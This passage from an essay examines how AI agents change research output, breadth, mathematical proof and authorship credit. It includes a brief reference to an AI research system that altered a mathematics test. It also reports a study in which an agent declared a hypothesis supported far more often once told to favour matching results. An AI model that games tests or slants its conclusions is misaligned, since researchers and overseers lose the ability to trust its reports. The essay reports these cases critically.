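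Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists (1.99 on average, compared with 2.89). But the AI papers covered less ground. Hao and colleagues converted papers into lists of numbers and measured the "diameter" of the space that random batches covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. This is most likely because AI needs data, so scientists who use it concentrate on subjects where data are plentiful.

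Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same original paper cite one another, which they call follow-on engagement. It was 22% lower when the original was an AI paper. Many people seem to have worked on the same popular result without using each other's work, which makes accidental duplication more likely.

Most of these data predate coding agents. The AI was usually a statistical tool such as a support vector machine, which sorts data into categories, or a neural network that recognizes images. Neither writes a researcher's code or runs experiments. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the early years of generative AI but regard that evidence as preliminary. They left out computer science and mathematics, so the results may not apply to machine-learning researchers.

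This study is also observational. It counts anyone who has published a paper that used AI as a user, and scientists who publish more are more likely to have such a paper, which may again partly explain the threefold difference in output. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, regardless of who wrote it, about 14% of scientists with 20 papers would count as users, compared with 3% of those with four. Users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because it remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

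### How one person can cover more while a field covers less

These findings may seem to contradict the idea that agents let a researcher pursue more directions, but both can be true. Suppose a field has *K* equally attractive directions and researchers choose among them at random. After *n* projects, the expected number of directions that somebody has worked on is

K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

In a hypothetical field with 1,000 directions and 1,000 researchers who each finish two projects, each researcher would cover about two directions, and together they would cover about 865. If agents tripled everyone's output, as in the time budget, but drew people toward the same 800 directions, each researcher would cover about six directions, but the field would cover only 800.

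The numbers are invented, and a fall of a fifth in the available directions is much larger than the narrowing that Hao and colleagues or Tang and Yang measured. With a fall of 5%, the field would cover about 950 directions, more than before. Both studies also compare AI work with human work, so neither shows that science as a whole became narrower. Still, the example shows why a researcher could find agents liberating while the field gains much less, because once people have tried most of the attractive directions, additional projects mostly repeat them.

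### More ways to answer the same question

In one recent study, agents were about as varied as people. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy, using the same survey data with which 73 human teams had already tested it. Each agent did the task 20 times with no memory of earlier attempts. They compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

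Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical models in its 20 attempts, Codex produced 359, and the 20 human teams produced 342. To compare these models, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded up to 174 choices for each one, such as which countries to include and how to measure immigration. They calculated the similarity of two models by dividing the number of choices the models shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. If two models each involve ten choices and share six, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43.

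The typical similarity was about 0.45 among the human teams' models and among Claude Code's, but 0.70 among Codex's. So Claude Code's models were as varied as the human teams', even though it ran three times as many. Codex ran about as many models as the human teams, but its models were much more alike. Both agents varied less than people in which countries they studied. Half of Claude Code's attempts used the 13 countries from the original study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

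This was a single problem with two agents, but it is good evidence that agents do not always settle on one standard method. One researcher can now get a range of analyses that used to require many independent teams. If the analyses agree, the answer is more trustworthy. Running more analyses does not add a research direction, though, because every attempt tested the same hypothesis, which people had chosen.

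Compared with the five starting papers, 90.4% of Tang and Yang's ideas contained a new method, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. Human researchers also spend much of their time applying new methods to old questions, so the 10.5% would be more informative with a comparable figure for them. Still, it is consistent with the continual learning studies, where agents rarely changed how anyone thought about the problem, and with models having become good at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem.

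Variety of method can also make it easier to select results that fit a hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to pick the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 2. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. A researcher who runs many analyses and reads only the conclusions could therefore get whichever answer the instructions favored.

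### Would human choice of questions remove the narrowing?

If agents mainly vary methods, people could supply the questions. A thousand researchers who each bring their own question to an agent should cover about as wide a range as they did without it, and they would investigate more of their questions.

Letting researchers choose the directions works less well if they pick from a list that an AI system wrote. Evans asked scientists to judge ideas that AI had generated from their own recent papers, and 6,749 responded. They preferred ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Each scientist's choices would then stay close to their earlier work. Different scientists would still choose different things, so human choice might keep a field broad even while individual researchers became more repetitive. Matsui found that people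 who publish alone cover a narrower range than people with coauthors, which suggests a similar risk for someone whose only collaborator is an agent.

People may also pick questions because agents can answer them cheaply. In Hao and colleagues' explanation for the narrowing, scientists made a similar choice to work where data were available. A machine-learning researcher with a dozen idle agents has the same kind of reason to prefer questions that can be answered with a small model and a public benchmark.

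Laboratories can try to prevent repetition. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), researchers told the proposal-generating agents to exclude mechanisms that earlier projects had explored. This should stop one laboratory from repeating itself, but two laboratories using the same model could still propose the same next idea, because neither would know what the other had excluded. Telling agents more about each other's work is not a reliable solution. When Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues showed agents one another's scores, the agents crowded around an early leader instead of exploring.

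Agent AlphaXiv also suggests that choosing a broad topic is not enough, because people chose the topics there and the agents still mostly diagnosed small problems. An operator who wanted 27 different studies would probably have had to frame 27 questions in some detail.

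## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and the dispute over credit

Mathematicians publish their open problems in precise terms, so much of the work of framing questions is already done. OpenAI gave about 4,000 of these problems to an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the problems. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

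The problems had little in common. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, lists 77 groups of papers in theoretical computer science and combinatorics alone. One group concerns faster matrix multiplication, another the number of colors needed to color the plane, and another the scheduling of jobs on three identical machines. The groups are separate research directions by almost any definition, and there are far more of them than a mathematician could expect to pursue in a career.

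*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot subscription. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that computing very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, total spending per problem with a result was $1,100 to $11,000. A mathematician with access to such a model could try 40 problems no harder than OpenAI's for $4,000 to $40,000 and expect progress on about four.

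That estimate assumes a single prompt is enough. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objects that OpenAI did not explain its procedure and that outsiders know nothing about the failure rate. The first objection is fair, since OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. The second is too strong, because 372 out of 4,000 implies that about 91% of the problems produced nothing OpenAI chose to publish.

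OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts made up about 2.4% of the total after only four days of reading.

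When one group publishes so much at once, an error in one paper can also affect others that rely on it. A 62-page proof about equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 2.4% chance of needing a repair or withdrawal, the chance that at least one did would be about 7%.

### Why mathematics allows so much breadth

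A human referee might need weeks to check one of these papers. A formal proof avoids most of that work by breaking the argument into steps basic enough for a computer to verify. Somebody writes the definitions and the theorem in a language such as Lean, then writes the proof, which Lean accepts only if every step follows from earlier ones. A reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even follow the argument.

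A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. If a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, for example, Lean will accept almost any theorem about them. This check is fairly easy for the release's main result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's library. Leech and colleagues noted, however, that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

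About a third of the results had formal proofs at first, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Leech and colleagues counted 42% a few days later, and the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reported about 45% of the papers in November. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs, but some of the difference may come from counting papers instead of problems. OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

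Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for this to be practical. In May 2026, researchers at Meta used AI to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors that human checking had missed in 47 published papers.

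Formal proofs greatly reduce the time spent judging results. If a referee needs 40 hours per problem, checking all 372 takes 14,880 hours, or almost eight years at 160 hours a month. If someone only has to compare each formal statement with the original problem, and each comparison takes an hour, checking them all takes a little over two months.

### Why machine-learning experiments have no equivalent

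The student with the sparse-attention idea wants to show that language models can ignore most distant words in long documents. That claim covers models and documents nobody has tested, so a table of scores can't logically prove it. Results from more datasets, baselines and repeated runs can make the claim more or less believable, and the student must decide when the evidence is good enough.

A computer can check the narrower question of whether the code gives the same score when it runs again. But a second training run can take as much computing as the first, while checking a finished formal proof should take far less than finding it. A second run can also repeat the original mistake, as with the altered mathematics test in Sakana AI's system.

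Lotz and Wenzel (2026) conclude in *Research with AI Agents* that automated checking works best when someone can specify the expected behavior in advance. The researcher's job is then to decide whether the test measures the right thing. In the OpenAI release, mathematicians had specified what would count as a solution before the model existed, but machine-learning researchers usually have to specify this for each new question. At 30 hours each, the time each TasteVal task took, preparing 372 questions would take one person nearly six years.

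Some machine-learning work is closer to mathematics, such as formalizing a theorem about a training algorithm or testing whether a faster program returns the same output as a slower one. Agents should let a researcher pursue the most directions on questions like these. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that in mathematics, too, people may choose problems because AI can handle them rather than because experts consider them important.

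### Who should get the credit?

An author's name on a paper gives that person credit, which helps them get hired or funded. It also identifies who is responsible for errors and helps establish who found the result first. Credit, responsibility and priority used to belong to one person or team because the same people had the idea, did the work and checked it. With delegated research, they can belong to different people.

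Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 other researchers wrote the Leiden Declaration, published in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community". The group argues that AI builds on a large body of human work and often fails to cite it, so crediting AI would hide the people whose ideas it used. They conclude that human authors must look for those sources themselves, and say so when they cannot find them.

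The blogger profbachman doubts in *The Leiden Declaration* that this will protect human credit for long. Mathematicians usually cite the results they use directly, but not the older results behind those. If nine tenths of new proofs came from AI and a paper cited 20 recent proofs at random, only about two would be by people. Human contributions would gradually disappear from view even if every citation were correct. This seems to be a gap in the declaration, because better attribution by each author does not change how far back citations go.

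OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). A company can at least correct its mistakes, as OpenAI did within a day, but its name does not show who chose the problems or improved the manuscripts. The missing credit matters less for OpenAI than for a young mathematician there who later applies for a university job.

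Listing Claude as an author may describe more accurately where the ideas came from. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recounts that in August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude did not prove the hypothesis in that attempt, but it produced a major partial result, which mathematicians then read and condensed. Naming the employee as the sole author would misrepresent who did the mathematics. However, Claude gains nothing from the credit and cannot take responsibility for an error in any ordinary sense.

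In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, made a different complaint, writing that the companies' push to solve problems "as a benchmark is detrimental to the science of mathematics". They accept that AI can solve major problems, but see a solution as only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. If they are right, OpenAI's 372 results should count for much less until people understand them, and those who explain them deserve a good share of the credit.

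The Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the October release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compares this to asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had requested all those new identities. Aaronson still wants human understanding at the center, because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could do much more with them. But Aaronson also points out that understanding and applying the ideas could be left to AI as well. If that works, the medallists can no longer argue that mathematics needs human understanding to progress. They would have to defend human understanding as valuable in itself, which many mathematicians would probably be happy to do.

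### Responsibility and priority

In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) argues that an author is the person who can answer for a text, even if they did not originate all of it. Bjerre cites a trial with 70 clinicians in which using AI as a second opinion raised diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 82% while they kept responsibility. On this view, delegation is harmless as long as people can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work.

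A November 2026 paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song is a good test of Bjerre's definition. It concerns minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points in a network using links with the lowest total weight. The three computer scientists say that AI generated the main ideas and that their own part was to verify and clarify them. By Bjerre's definition they are clearly the authors, since they can defend the argument. Someone who thinks authorship belongs to whoever had the idea would disagree. Readers can judge the researchers' contribution because they disclosed how they worked.

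This definition also limits how many projects one person can sign. Lotz and Wenzel argue that only people able to check a result can bear responsibility for it. An agent might give a mathematician forty proofs in a month, but a mathematician who has time to understand only two can answer for only those two. Formal proofs make it easier to answer for correctness, but they help much less with an author's other responsibilities, such as checking that the result is new and the citations are right. Lotz and Wenzel report that between a quarter and a half of the citations from current web-searching models do not support the claims they accompany.

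AI-produced proofs are already causing disputes over priority. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. About 10,000 AI agents had produced it in 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using Claude and Codex on the same line of work for about a year, and had posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after the company heard about their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts.

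Whoever is right, the speed changes what a researcher can safely discuss. A mathematician can describe a promising approach at a conference and still finish first if competitors need months to act on the hint, but if they need only four days, just saying that the approach seems to work may let one of them finish first. Jim Portegies, who convened the Leiden group, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that with AI proofs "we retreat behind closed doors" because of the commercial interest. More secrecy would also make it more likely that several people unknowingly pursue the same direction.

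OpenAI sought advice before the October release. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 21, the company said its model had resolved more than 100 open problems and had surprised its own mathematicians. Some of the people it approached declined to form a company board and set up an independent group of nine instead. The advisory group takes no payment and publishes its recommendations, but OpenAI makes the final decisions. The company says it drew on the group's advice, and the release included protocols for citations and revisions.

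### New rules for papers, grants and jobs

Disclosure is the most common demand. The Leiden group wants every paper to have a section on the tools and computing resources used, and notes that many journals and publishers already have guidelines. Germany's main research funder, the DFG, also asks for transparency about AI. The strongest objection is that disclosure may put honest authors at a disadvantage. If readers think less of a paper because AI helped, people have a reason to keep quiet, and most of the dissertations in which Gross and colleagues detected AI writing did not disclose it. Lotz and Wenzel say that AI use is not in itself a sign of a work's value, and authors will probably disclose more honestly if reviewers come to agree.

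Limits per author, such as arXiv's two submissions a month, are easier to enforce, but they apply only to people who need that outlet. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to post OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on arXiv, while the company could put them all on GitHub in a day. Such a limit therefore restricts a productive individual more than a company with its own audience.

Machine-learning conferences have received large numbers of AI-written submissions, and reviewers are running out of time. The International Conference on Learning Representations now offers authors an AI review when they submit and lets them decide how to respond. This could help them fix some obvious mistakes before a person reads the paper, but they may also learn to satisfy the AI reviewer without improving the research. In Agent AlphaXiv, AI referees that read only the text often repeated an objection after the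 author had fixed the problem, so following their advice could also waste time.

Funders have a similar problem with grant proposals. Lotz and Wenzel cite an American analysis that found proposals written with AI were closer to ideas that had already been funded. They suggest that researchers use AI to compare an idea with the literature and submit only if it is new, which would leave reviewers with fewer and better proposals. This depends on restraint, and a researcher who submits one careful proposal while competitors each submit five may have a lower chance of funding. Lotz and Wenzel also see a growing need for alternatives to funding by proposal.

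Some mathematicians are trying to get checking and explanation recognized as work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *oai-math-revised* that OpenAI's papers can be hard to understand and may have incomplete citations. They set up a public site where anyone from students to professors can improve the manuscripts, and they are recruiting reviewers for each subject. Schmitt also helped write the Leiden Declaration. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

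One could object that this turns mathematicians into unpaid editors for a company, and that AI may soon write the explanations too. In OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people had already prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. Checking is also hard to reward fairly. Someone who reads a proof for a month and finds nothing wrong has done useful work, but a committee can't easily tell them from someone who skimmed it. A rewritten proof or a successful replication is easier to evaluate, so credit will probably go to those first.

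*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that the publication system assumes authors have checked their work before anyone else sees it. If authors stop doing so, a long list of papers may mainly show how much computing time somebody could afford, which is a reason to give paper counts less weight. The Leiden group adds that hiring and funding may begin to reward AI use for its own sake, which would hurt researchers who lack access to the best models or refuse to use them.

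Paper counts are hard to replace. They are crude, but they let a committee compare a candidate from an unknown university with one whose adviser is famous. Relying more on recommendation letters would favor the candidate with the famous adviser. The committee could read a few of each candidate's papers and ask the candidate to explain them, which would test whether they can answer for their work. The committee would have to choose the papers itself, because a candidate with forty papers may understand only the four they prepared for the interview.
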